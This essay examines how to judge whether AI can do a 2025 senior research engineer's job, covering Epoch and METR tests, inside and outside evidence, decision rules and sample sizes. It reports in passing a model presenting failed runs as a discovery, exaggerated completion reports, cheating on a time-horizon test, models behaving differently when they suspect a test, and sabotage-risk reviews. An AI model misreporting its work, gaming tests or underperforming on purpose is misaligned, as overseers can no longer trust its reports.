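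In October, Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

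Epoch scored the results against a list of requirements it would apply to its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. The models did best on well-defined coding and data analysis, and were worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

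This is the kind of problem a senior engineer deals with. The code ran and produced a finished report, so a program that only checked for a report would have passed it. Recognizing that the result was worthless took someone who knew the experiment's purpose.

Epoch tested six newer models in November, and none met its standard for employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason not to use them as judges.

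A model can meet 82% of the requirements and finish none of the tasks, because a task counts as done only when nothing important is missing. Suppose each task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. It would meet all 20 only 0.82^20 of the time, or about 2%. To finish half of the tasks, it would have to meet nearly 97% of the requirements. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true relationship is less steep, but the average score can still rise for a long time while few tasks pass, and then many can pass within a few months.

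Upwork scores jobs in a similar way. Its test, described in People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, used 322 jobs that freelancers had completed for real clients. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked some as critical. An agent failed the job if it missed any critical criterion. This is fairer than requiring an agent to meet every criterion, as long as the experts decide which ones are critical before they see the AI's work.

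Epoch's changes to its task list also make its results harder to use for settling a bet. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Removing such tasks helps testers find out what AI still can't do, but if they always drop the tasks that AI has mastered, they can report every year that it fails all the rest. A bet needs a fixed list that keeps the tasks AI has already passed, for the same reason that Greenblatt fixed the job at 2025.

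Hong and colleagues also give no average score for employees working alone on a first attempt. They set the bar at 100%, the point at which Epoch would be happy to hand over a task, and show a designer's clean chart beside Fable 5.1's cluttered one. Ho mentions that he normally gets many helpful comments on his own drafts. His colleagues' first drafts might score 90%, or as low as 75%, which would put them behind Fable 5.2.

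### Tests and praise that borrow the job title

Testers at Every, a media and software company, gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 91 out of 100 on the company's "senior-engineer benchmark", compared with 63 for Opus, according to the newsletter Rift Dispatch. The benchmark's name makes it seem more relevant to Greenblatt's claim, but the newsletter doesn't describe the tasks or the judges, or give a score for a human senior engineer.

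What the 91 means depends on those details. If experienced engineers average 90 on projects from their own jobs, the 91 would be among the best evidence so far. If the tasks are well-specified coding problems like those a senior engineer would give a junior colleague, the test belongs with the benchmarks that a program can score. The 28-point gap is easier to interpret, since it suggests that one model was much better than another at whatever the test contains.

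Testimonials have similar problems. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Tom Pritchard, a staff engineer at the online-shopping company Shopify, said, "It feels like working with another staff-level engineer." Staff engineer is the grade above senior at many companies. In the full quotation, in TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, Pritchard explains the comparison. He brings the model a loose idea and refines it with the model's help over a few turns. He can then almost always tell it to go ahead and trust it to finish with little intervention.

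This deserves some weight because Pritchard does the kind of job in question and is talking about vague ideas rather than well-defined exercises. But he is still describing work with a colleague, in which he supplies the idea, recognises when the plan is good enough and approves it. TechRadar mentions no test behind his remark, and he didn't need one to say how the work felt.

Companies also choose whom to quote at a launch. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the launch testimonials as "still AI-written", though he found them more substantial than earlier ones. On its product page, Anthropic credits Fable 5.2 with "strong architectural judgment" on large, loosely defined problems. That would be a senior skill, but the page's results table compares the model only with other AI models, so readers can't tell how the model's judgment compares with an engineer's.

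### A fair comparison with a senior engineer

METR's maintainers did not know which fixes came from AI, the freelance index uses whole projects, and Epoch gives its models the context a new employee would have. A fair test of Greenblatt's claim would combine these features. It would also have a group of senior engineers do the same tasks under the same conditions, which none of the three tests does.

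The testers should draw tasks at random from a record of what senior engineers did in 2025, in proportion to the hours spent on each kind of work. For research engineers, they could start from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides the work of an AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. (O\*NET is the US government's database of occupations.) Epoch's list is a first attempt, based on published research and brainstorming, so someone would still have to find out how much time engineers spend on each task. The sample should include reviewing a colleague's design, answering a vague request, and deciding that a project isn't worth doing, and it would need many more tasks than Epoch's 11.

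The AI and the engineers should start with the same documents, code and messages. This is hard to arrange because an engineer who has spent years on a system knows much that isn't written down, and she may remember how the original problem was solved. Engineers from a neighbouring team would be a reasonable compromise, because they know the company but not the answers. Both sides should also be able to ask the same person questions and revise their work after the same number of reviews. METR suggests a similar comparison for future research, measuring how long AI agents and people take to reach a finished fix.

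At least two judges should then review each piece of work separately, without knowing who did it. Hiding this will be difficult if AI has a recognisable style, so the judges should also guess who did each piece. If they guess right most of the time, the blinding has failed. Some mistakes, such as a poor choice of database, can look fine in review and cause trouble a year later, so the judges should review the work again after several months of real use.

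The AI's results should be compared with the senior engineers' own. Suppose the judges accept 68% of the engineers' work, as METR's maintainers did with the human fixes, and 65% of the AI's. The AI would then be close to doing the job, unless its failures were much more serious. The judges should therefore record the severity of each failure as well as the number of failures, since an unclear comment does less harm than code that deletes customer records.

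None of the studies or endorsements above amounts to this comparison. Cost is a weak reason for not running it. If three senior engineers each did 50 tasks averaging two days, their 300 working days would cost $360,000 at $150 an hour. Judges would add to that, but $360,000 is only about the list price of seven months of AI use by OpenAI's median researcher. It would be harder to persuade a company to give its 2025 records, including private messages and abandoned plans, to testers it doesn't control. Even then, as with Anthropic's CoBench, the testers could use only problems that somebody had already noticed.

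## Combining inside reports with outside tests

Until a company opens its 2025 records to independent testers, an adjudicator will have to combine the company's account of its own engineers with outsiders' tests of whatever model they can access. The two can conflict even if both are accurate, because they may cover different systems doing different work.

### How both can be right

Outside testers, unlike insiders, may not have the newest model. Anthropic's released models were consistent with a single jump in ability, and METR saw a lasting acceleration only when it added three models the public had never used.

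Outsiders using the same model still lack the company's code and context. An agent at Anthropic can search years of the company's documents and use tools that its engineers have spent months adapting. An insurer that bought the same model last week has none of this. AI could therefore replace a senior engineer at the first company but not at the second, and truthful reports from the two would seem to contradict each other.

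Outsiders usually spend less, too. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their own AIs with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The gap is smaller for professional testers. METR allowed up to $10,000 per run in its contest to speed up model training, but OpenAI's heaviest users use more than twice that in a day.

Safeguards on a released model can also affect outside tests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it had the weaker Opus 4.8 answer most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. This affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but an engineer who fixes security holes would run into it far more often, and a test with many security tasks would partly measure Opus 4.8. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points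 out that staff inside AI companies may have versions without the usual filters.

Fable 5.2 blocks fewer requests, but it has a limit that matters more for Greenblatt's claim. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that during training, Anthropic held back the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising code for AI chips. In those areas it performs about as well as Opus 5.5. Research engineers do this kind of work, so if a company trained an unrestricted version for its own staff, outside tests would be least accurate for the job the bet is about.

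Models may also behave differently when they treat a task as a possible test. Fable 5.2 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, referred to a possible test in their output more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that treats a task as a test might check its work more carefully than usual, or it might do less than it could. The score could therefore be too high or too low, so the adjudicator can't correct it just by adding a few points.

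Testers who get a model before its release may have little time to test it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures, with much of the research done by AI. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, decided not to give a formal assessment of the model because designing the experiments would have taken too long. The European Union's code of practice for such models recommends at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

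Most of these differences make a model look worse in outside tests than in the company's own experience, but the reverse also happens. Mythos Preview did extremely well on formal tests, yet Anthropic's staff found it a poor substitute for a colleague.

### How far behind outsiders are

The delay between insiders and outsiders getting a model has ranged from weeks to most of a year.

| Model | When insiders had it | When outsiders got it | Gap |
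|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Main training finished around August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | A forerunner existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |
| GPT-5 | By 10 July 2025, when METR received a version | 7 August 2025 | At least 4 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, selected partners only | 6 weeks |
| Fable 5, of similar ability to Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, as Mythos Preview | June 2026, general sale | About 15 weeks |
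| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 2026 | Still unreleased on 5 November 2026 | More than 3 months |

These figures don't form a trend, because they start from different events. The 15-week figure is the most useful for a bet. Anthropic described Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so Anthropic's staff had this level of ability for roughly 15 weeks before any engineer elsewhere could buy it. Even then, access was not secure, since Anthropic later suspended both models for a time.

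Buck gives the closest thing to a systematic estimate in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, published by Redwood Research. His median guess is that working at a leading AI company would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and staff he asked at AI companies gave similar answers. But his estimate covers everything an employee learns that bears on safety, including how companies train their models, and he thought employees' head start on capabilities alone had become small. He would like someone to do a proper survey.

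If time horizons double every 129 days, as in METR's trend, they grow by a factor of 1.25 during a six-week delay, 1.5 during 2.5 months and nearly 1.8 during 15 weeks. Even the largest of these increases is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Mythos Preview, whose upper limit was more than six times its lower one. So at today's pace, the delay matters less than the choice of tasks. If progress were twice as fast, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 3 in 15 weeks.

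Buck expects competition to shorten the delay for now. But if one company pulls well ahead, perhaps because its AI speeds up its research, it will face less pressure to release anything. Delaney and colleagues add that a company may not want to sell its rivals a model that would speed up their research too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models that had learned from it. The gap could therefore be widest when Greenblatt's bet needs settling.

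### What the word "or" is worth

The "either … or" in Greenblatt's offer could mean that he keeps the money after a yes from either source, or only after a yes from both.

Some illustrative numbers show how different these rules are. Suppose inside reports detect a real milestone 80% of the time and announce a false one 10% of the time. For outside tests, suppose the figures are 50% and 3%, because testers often lack the best model but have less reason to exaggerate. If the two sources make their mistakes independently, then

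detection with "either" = 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%

false alarms with "either" = 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 = 12.7%

Requiring both gives a detection rate of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.3%. The last two columns of the table use Bayes' rule, starting from a 20% chance that AI can do the job.

| Rule | Detects a real milestone | False alarm | Chance the milestone is real after a "yes" | Chance it is real without a "yes" |
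|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside report alone | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Outside test alone | 50% | 3% | 81% | 11% |
| Either | 90% | 12.7% | 64% | 3% |
| Both | 40% | 0.3% | 97% | 13% |

On these numbers, Greenblatt would keep the money 28% of the time under "either" and 8% of the time under "both". The difference is worth about $15,000 of the $75,000, so the two men would have been arguing over that amount without disagreeing about AI. That sum is more than Grilo's usual limit for a whole bet.

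Neither rule does well when the sources disagree. The chance that the milestone is real is 51% if only the company says yes, and 48% if only the testers do. An adjudicator with only these two answers has about an even chance of being right, whether they rule yes or no. Yet the "either" rule treats both cases as a clear yes, and the "both" rule treats them as a clear no.

Greenblatt may have meant only that the adjudicator could consider both kinds of evidence and decide how to weigh them. That would be the most accurate approach if the adjudicator weighed evidence well, but the bettors would have to trust the adjudicator's judgement more than the rule.

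The argument for accepting either an inside report or an outside test is that it catches the milestone early, while people can still intervene. A rule that requires outside tests could miss the milestone if the company never releases the model. If half of all models able to do the job stayed internal, outside tests might detect 25% of real milestones instead of 50%. Requiring both kinds of evidence would then detect only 20%, while accepting either would still detect 85%.

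The argument for "both" is that it protects against hype, and that argument gets stronger the longer a bet runs. Suppose AI never becomes able to do the job, and the adjudicator reviews new evidence once a year for five years. If each year's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49% under "either" and 1.5% under "both". In practice, errors would probably recur from year to year, which would lower both figures. Even so, a company has many opportunities to exaggerate before 2031, and under "either" the adjudicator has to believe it only once to produce a false alarm.

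### When both sources make the same mistake

The 97% for "both" depends heavily on the two sources making errors independently. Suppose that in 1% of cases where AI can't do the job, the same error produces a false yes from both sources, while each source's overall false-alarm rate stays the same. The false-alarm rate for "both" then rises from 0.3% to 1.2%, and the chance that AI can do the job after two yeses falls to 89%. If every false yes from the outside test coincides with one from the inside report, that chance falls to 77%. The figure for "either" rises slightly, to 69% in this worst case, because fewer cases get a false yes from at least one source.

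A company and its outside testers could make the same error. Both might rely on tasks that a program can score and mistake success on these for the ability to handle vague requests. An outsider may also have to borrow the company's evidence. Cheating had made the time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol inconclusive, but METR still reasonably concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. If OpenAI's scores had been wrong, METR's conclusion could have been wrong too, so an adjudicator should not count METR and OpenAI as two independent sources on that model.

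Both sources can also miss the same milestone, because a company that hides its best model from testers is unlikely to publish a report about it. Accepting more kinds of evidence does not help when the company releases neither. If secrecy hides one real milestone in ten from both sources, and their overall detection rates stay the same, accepting evidence from either source detects 86% of real milestones instead of 90%.

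### METR's verdict on the February report

METR combined both kinds of evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It found the inside evidence inadequate, but because of evidence from outside the company, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

Besides the staff survey, Anthropic gave METR, in correspondence, an analysis of how staff used the model, the model's scores on the capability index, and examples of its mistakes. METR considered these meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, but not enough. Without its own tests and the months of public use with no credible reports of automation, METR would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the report's flaws as critical.

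METR considered how much each piece of evidence could support and let strong outside evidence make up for a weak survey, rather than applying a fixed rule that either source was enough or that both were required. This was easier because all the evidence supported the same conclusion. It would have been much harder if the surveyed staff had answered yes.

METR said that progress could speed up enormously before full automation, for example if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction. This example also matters for Greenblatt's bet, because the research engineers' job would be automated even though AI research as a whole was not. A verdict like METR's could therefore be correct without settling the bet.

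### When silence is evidence

METR (2026) also relied on the absence of news in its March review of a separate Anthropic report, which covered the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR said it would have been less confident without weeks of public use that produced no major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability.

A lack of public reports that a model can do a senior engineer's job is evidence that it can't only to the extent that people would have reported it if it could. Suppose a released model had a 90% chance of prompting a credible public report within a few months if it could do the job, and a 5% chance if it couldn't. The chance of no report is then 10% if the model can do the job and 95% if it can't, so seeing no report in that time would lower a 20% probability that it can to under 3%.

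The 90% is realistic only if many people are using the model on the right kind of work, have enough money and time to set it up properly, and are willing to talk about the result. Silence in the week after a release means almost nothing, since a company could hardly have handed over a senior engineer's job by then. If AI had automated a whole branch of science, the many new results would be hard to miss, but an insurance company that had replaced three engineers might mention it to nobody, and might prefer that its competitors didn't know. METR's argument from silence is therefore weaker when applied to Greenblatt's claim.

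The absence of public reports is even weaker evidence that an unreleased model can't do the job. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that public scrutiny of released systems reveals problems, and that purely internal use removes this scrutiny. Only the company's employees can report what the model does, and most of them have promised not to. Suppose the chance of a credible public report is 20% if the unreleased model can do the job and 2% if it can't. Silence then lowers a 20% probability that it can do the job only to 17%. Silence is still some evidence, because insiders leak and AI companies like to boast, as some of the researchers interviewed about AI research automation pointed out.

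METR stated that its review did not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using for more than ten weeks when the review appeared. Anyone who took the public's uneventful experience with Opus 4.6 as evidence about Anthropic's best model would have been judging a model that almost nobody outside the company had used.

### Accepting a report until a test confirms it

A staged rule is meant to combine the speed of accepting either kind of evidence with most of the protection of requiring both. The adjudicator provisionally accepts a credible inside report. The verdict becomes final if outsiders can confirm it once they have the model, and lapses if they test the model properly and it fails.

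The gain comes from letting outsiders test later. With the earlier numbers, outside tests detected only half of real milestones, partly because testers didn't have access to the right model. Suppose waiting until that model is released raises their detection rate to 80% and leaves their false-alarm rate at 3%.

| Stage | Chance that the milestone is real |
|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 20% |
| A credible inside report, accepted provisionally | 67% |
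| An outside test confirms it | 98% |
| An outside test fails to confirm it | 29% |

The rule would confirm 64% of real milestones, compared with 40% if the adjudicator required both answers immediately. The false-alarm rate would be 0.3% either way. A failed test would also be more informative, because testers could no longer blame it on having the wrong model.

For a bet with a deadline, the milestone should count from the date of the inside report. If a company reports reaching it in December 2030 and testers confirm this in April 2031, Greenblatt should win. But the testers would have to use the model the company reported on, or one no better, because a successor released 15 weeks later might pass a test that the December model would have failed.

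The wait should be long enough to cover a normal release and a proper test. Six months would have covered the 15 weeks between Mythos Preview's first use by staff and the sale of Fable 5, with time left for the 20 working days in the European code. It would not have been long enough for GPT-4 or o1. A six-month wait costs the bettors only about $1,700 in interest on $75,000 at 4.5%. Delaying a government's safety precautions for that long could do much more harm, so the provisional verdict should be enough for officials to act on, and they can relax the precautions if the test does not confirm it.

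The staged rule works least well when the company never releases the model, which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes can happen. The probability then stays near 67%, because a missing test is not a failed one. Counting it as a failure would let a company decide the bet by keeping its model private, while counting it as confirmation would settle the bet on an unchecked announcement. The best substitute is probably for independent testers to run their test on the unreleased model inside the company. METR has already tested internal models at four companies, so this is feasible, but the company has to agree, and Greenblatt and Grilo had no way to make it do so.

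## How to write a criterion that can be checked

Greenblatt and Grilo could not have forced a company to let testers in, but they could have agreed in advance who would get the money if it refused. A resolution criterion, the written rule for deciding who won, has to cover that case and nine other things: the job as it existed in a stated year, the tasks that represent the job and how to choose them, the people the AI must match, the help it may have, its budget and time limit, the pass mark, the evidence that counts, the adjudicator, and the deadline. Greenblatt's offer included the year, the deadline, and some detail about the evidence.

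Several people have tried to write criteria for very similar claims. Many of their attempts are on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on one another's questions and whoever wrote a question normally decides the answer.

### Engineers on Manifold

Manifold's *AI for AI 2* (2024) asks when AI will be able to do "senior-level" machine-learning engineering, and it specifies a good deal that Greenblatt's offer left out. The AI must be able to do the job senior engineers did in 2024, even if those engineers are all still employed doing something slightly different. It has to do the work itself, not just talk a person through it. One sample task is to implement, test and benchmark the method in a research paper, working from the paper alone. The rules also include a one-month limit on changing them.

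The human standard is much weaker because nobody but the author can check it. The AI should be better than the engineers the author knows at "random ML start ups" but may be worse than those they know at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The question also covers only the technical part of the job, which makes it easier to judge but leaves out much of the explaining and persuading that senior engineers do.

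Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* includes the prediction that AI will be able to do everything a computer science degree teaches. When a user asked why this wasn't already true, the author replied that it would count once there was an "established consensus" that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. That is a different claim, since an AI could pass every exam in the degree and still be a poor employee. It also isn't clear whose consensus counts. AI companies, their critics and working engineers might never agree, in which case the answer would be no whatever AI could do. The author refused to include questions that nobody could settle accurately, such as whether OpenAI has a secret model helping with its research, which is almost exactly the question Greenblatt's "credible reports" would have to settle.

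The most instructive dispute is under Manifold's *Will the first AI model that saturates Humanity's Last Exam be employable*. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The market's creator, who works at the software company ZeroPath, promised to judge whether the first model to score 75 on the exam could cost-effectively replace one of the company's engineers, or let the company do the same work with fewer people. After about 20 people had bet, the creator announced that "fewer people" meant 60% of the team. This was sensible, because ordinary developer tools might also shrink a team slightly. But one bettor objected that this was a new and much harder test, and that such changes should be made before people bet. The creator relented and changed the figure to 80%.

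The original wording suggests that a team of ten would lose one engineer, the first clarification suggests four, and the second suggests two. These losses correspond to productivity uplifts of 1.11, 1.67 and 1.25, so the question was now about productivity rather than replacement. The same bettor added that the company might keep all its engineers and attempt more. Another user asked whether an unreleased model would count, which the criterion did not settle. A model that was too expensive to use would fail, because the replacement had to be cost-effective. The exam's questions might also leak into training data, in which case the "first model" to reach 75 would be an unimpressive one that had seen the answers.

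Ambiguous forecasts are hard to grade, even when forecasters grade themselves and no money is at stake. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded forecasts since 2018: 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 "partial". Half of the ten graded in 2026 were partial. One of these had predicted that agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery. Several groups reported discoveries, but people did not broadly agree on whether they mattered. A bet that can be graded "partial" needs a rule for dividing the money.

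Careful drafting helps, but the evidence needed to check a criterion may still be unavailable. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that the forecasting site Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. They also had an expert check 100 questions written by their own AI system. Three needed annulling, all because the data was unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped one set of figures, and the sources named in the other two questions did not publish the required data.

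Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* is about one of OpenAI's tests of research ability. The question resolves as ambiguous if OpenAI publishes no results in 2026. If OpenAI changes the tasks, the latest official version counts. This second rule allows the question to be resolved after a change, but it also lets the company being measured make the test easier or harder after people have bet.

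### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he expected the company to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026. On 6 September OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

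OpenAI did not specify which measurement showed this, or how often the system had to succeed. Its most relevant figure was that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Those tasks are shorter than "a few days", and an AI classifier judged whether they succeeded. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

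The wording had also changed a little. In an interview reported by The Decoder, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had described an autonomous intern that people could delegate a few days' work to. By September the work was "well-defined" and the intern was "under human direction". This may not be a retreat, since human interns also need direction and usually get well-defined tasks. But the change matters when a criterion requires autonomy. FutureSearch, which was forecasting a milestone with that requirement, put its probability at only 43% after the announcement, largely because it was unclear whether OpenAI's intern qualified.

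OpenAI has a better case on a looser criterion. Manifold's *AI for AI 1* requires a model that the question's author could use instead of hiring an intern, and it allows rough code with bugs. The Information reported that in July the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. The model would meet the criterion if the question's author felt the same way.

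OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Unless OpenAI decides well before then how much less human input is required, it will again be able to judge for itself whether it has met its target.

### Greenblatt's checkpoints for Anthropic

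In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and described it as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published that November, Greenblatt tried to make this forecast specific enough to be shown false.

He replaced the comparison to Nobel laureates with three things that such an AI should be able to do: fully or almost fully automate AI research and development, do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company in most relevant fields, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. Automation still counts as "almost full" if people very occasionally settle a trade-off between priorities, as long as waiting for them doesn't slow progress much. The AI doesn't have to do all these jobs at once, because there may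 not be enough chips. He read "early 2027" generously, as the first half of the year, and would consider the forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of the three by the start of July.

This forecast is far easier to check than "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", Anthropic's shorthand for the same idea, but it doesn't cover every outcome. If AI can automate AI research by July 2027 but not most office jobs, the forecast is neither clearly false nor fully true. Greenblatt gave it about a 6% chance.

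He also wanted earlier evidence, so he worked backwards. He assumed that Anthropic expected fairly smooth progress to powerful AI in March 2027, and he took the sequence of events from the AI 2027 scenario. Since less time was left than in the scenario, he compressed its schedule to about 60%. The scenario has superhuman coders six months before AI at the level he had in mind. Compressed, that gap is about three and a half months, so research engineering would be fully or almost fully automated in December 2026. By then AI should also be working much faster than people and on a much larger scale.

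The last column of the table compares his checkpoints with the evidence so far.

| Checkpoint | What AI should do if the forecast is on track | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Make research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually succeed at day-long tasks | Roughly met in April |
| June 2026 | Make them almost 3 times as fast, usually succeed at two-week tasks, and usually write efficient code for running a given model on an unfamiliar chip | Probably missed |
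| September 2026 | Make them about 5 times as fast, usually succeed at tasks of many months, and do a junior engineer's job with a little management | Missed |
| December 2026 | Automate research engineering fully or almost fully | Not close at the start of the month |

The first checkpoint was met nearly on time. Greenblatt halved METR's time horizon to estimate how long a task AI could do inside a company. This reduces METR's 17.4 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview to 8.7 hours, or about a working day. He also guessed in April that AI was making research engineering about 1.75 times as fast.

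Later checkpoints required much faster progress. In November, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at only a quarter of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Those tasks vary in size, so this isn't an exact test of the June checkpoint, but a quarter is hard to reconcile with the checkpoint's "usually". The best evidence against the September checkpoint is that Anthropic still listed unverified guesses and exaggerated reports of completion among its best model's main weaknesses. Greenblatt had expected AI at that stage to be fairly good at noticing its own failures.

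Full automation of research engineering would require remarkable progress within a few weeks. In the autumn, Anthropic's staff still considered AI's fully autonomous contributions minor, and every model that Epoch AI tested fell short of its standard for employees. Anthropic reports that Claude can work out how to solve an underspecified engineering problem, so people need to supply only the goal. But it adds that large gaps remain in the judgement needed to choose goals, including in engineering.

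Missing the December checkpoint would make the forecast less likely but wouldn't refute it, because Anthropic never agreed to Greenblatt's schedule and a sudden breakthrough could still come. Suppose someone thinks powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2027, and that the checkpoint has an 80% chance of being met if the forecast is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. A miss should lower their 50% to 17%. Under the same assumptions, someone who started at Greenblatt's 6% should drop to a little over 1%.

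Greenblatt's own forecast was too cautious. He expected AI in December 2026 to be roughly at the March checkpoint, which it reached about eight months earlier. He extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of the year, and Mythos Preview had reached both by April. He also badly underestimated AI on easy-to-verify software projects. Anthropic's forecast was therefore wrong about the hardest milestone, and Greenblatt, its best-known critic, was wrong about the easier ones. Without dated checkpoints, each side could have cited only the evidence that supported its view.

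He also wrote down in advance how much he would change his mind. If the June checkpoint had been met, he would have given full automation of AI research by the end of April 2027 about a 20% chance. This is a good habit because it can be tempting to dismiss a surprising result as unimportant afterwards.

### How many tasks are enough

Greenblatt's checkpoints refer to tasks chosen at random from the company's engineering work. He admitted that dividing large projects into tasks and sampling them might be messy, but didn't go into the details. A criterion for a bet needs to specify those details and include enough tasks to distinguish skill from luck.

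Suppose an AI succeeds at 24 of 30 tasks, which is 80%. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range of plausible true rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a score of 24 out of 30, the range is about 63% to 90%, so the AI might be much worse than an engineer who succeeds 80% of the time, or clearly better. If the pass mark were 24 out of 30, an AI with a true success rate of 70% would pass about 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% would fail 39% of the time.

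For a bet about replacement, the AI's score also has to be compared with the score of engineers, which luck affects too. No test can show that the two are exactly equal, so the bettors must choose a margin, meaning how much worse the AI may be and still count as doing the job. Suppose they choose 10 percentage points. They also accept a 5% chance of passing an AI that is really 10 points worse, and want an 80% chance of passing one that is really as good as the engineers. If the engineers succeed 80% of the time, the number of tasks for each side is

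n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.10² ≈ 198

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for the 5% and the 80%. The margin matters enormously because the formula squares it.

| How much worse the AI may be | Tasks needed for each side |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 |
| 15 points | 88 |
| 10 points | 198 |
| 5 points | 792 |

With a 10-point margin and 200 tasks a side, if the engineers succeed at 160, the AI has to succeed at 154 or more. A score of 140 is only 10 points lower than the engineers' score, but it isn't enough to pass with any confidence, because an AI that scored 140 could easily be 15 or more points worse. The test needs fewer tasks if the AI is better. If the AI's true success rate were 85%, about 80 tasks a side would be enough.

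These numbers are correct only if the results of different tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks include ten from each of 20 projects, an AI that misunderstands a project may fail all ten. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same project, the 200 tasks give only as much precision as about 71 independent ones, so it is better to take a few tasks from each of many projects. Giving the AI and the engineers the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because some tasks are hard for everyone. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, about 100 shared tasks give the same precision as 200 separate tasks for each group.

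The bettors should also limit the number of tests. If Greenblatt could demand one every year for five years, an AI that was always exactly 10 points worse would have a 23% chance of passing at least once.

### The clause rewritten

Greenblatt's clause was one sentence with a short note on the job. The version below has the same stakes, deadline and 2025 job, and uses the research engineer rather than the software engineer. Greenblatt keeps the $50,000 if an AI meets these terms, and otherwise pays Grilo $75,000.

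1. By 31 December 2030, an AI system can do the job that senior research engineers who did not manage people did in 2025. This includes design, code review, finding faults, answering vague requests and advising against bad projects. It excludes work that depends on looking at images or screens.
2. By the end of 2027, the adjudicators collect at least 1,000 pieces of work from the 2025 records of at least 20 AI companies, research groups or open-source AI projects. They draw 200 at random, in proportion to the hours that engineers spent on each kind of work, and keep them secret. Nobody may drop a task because AI can already do it.
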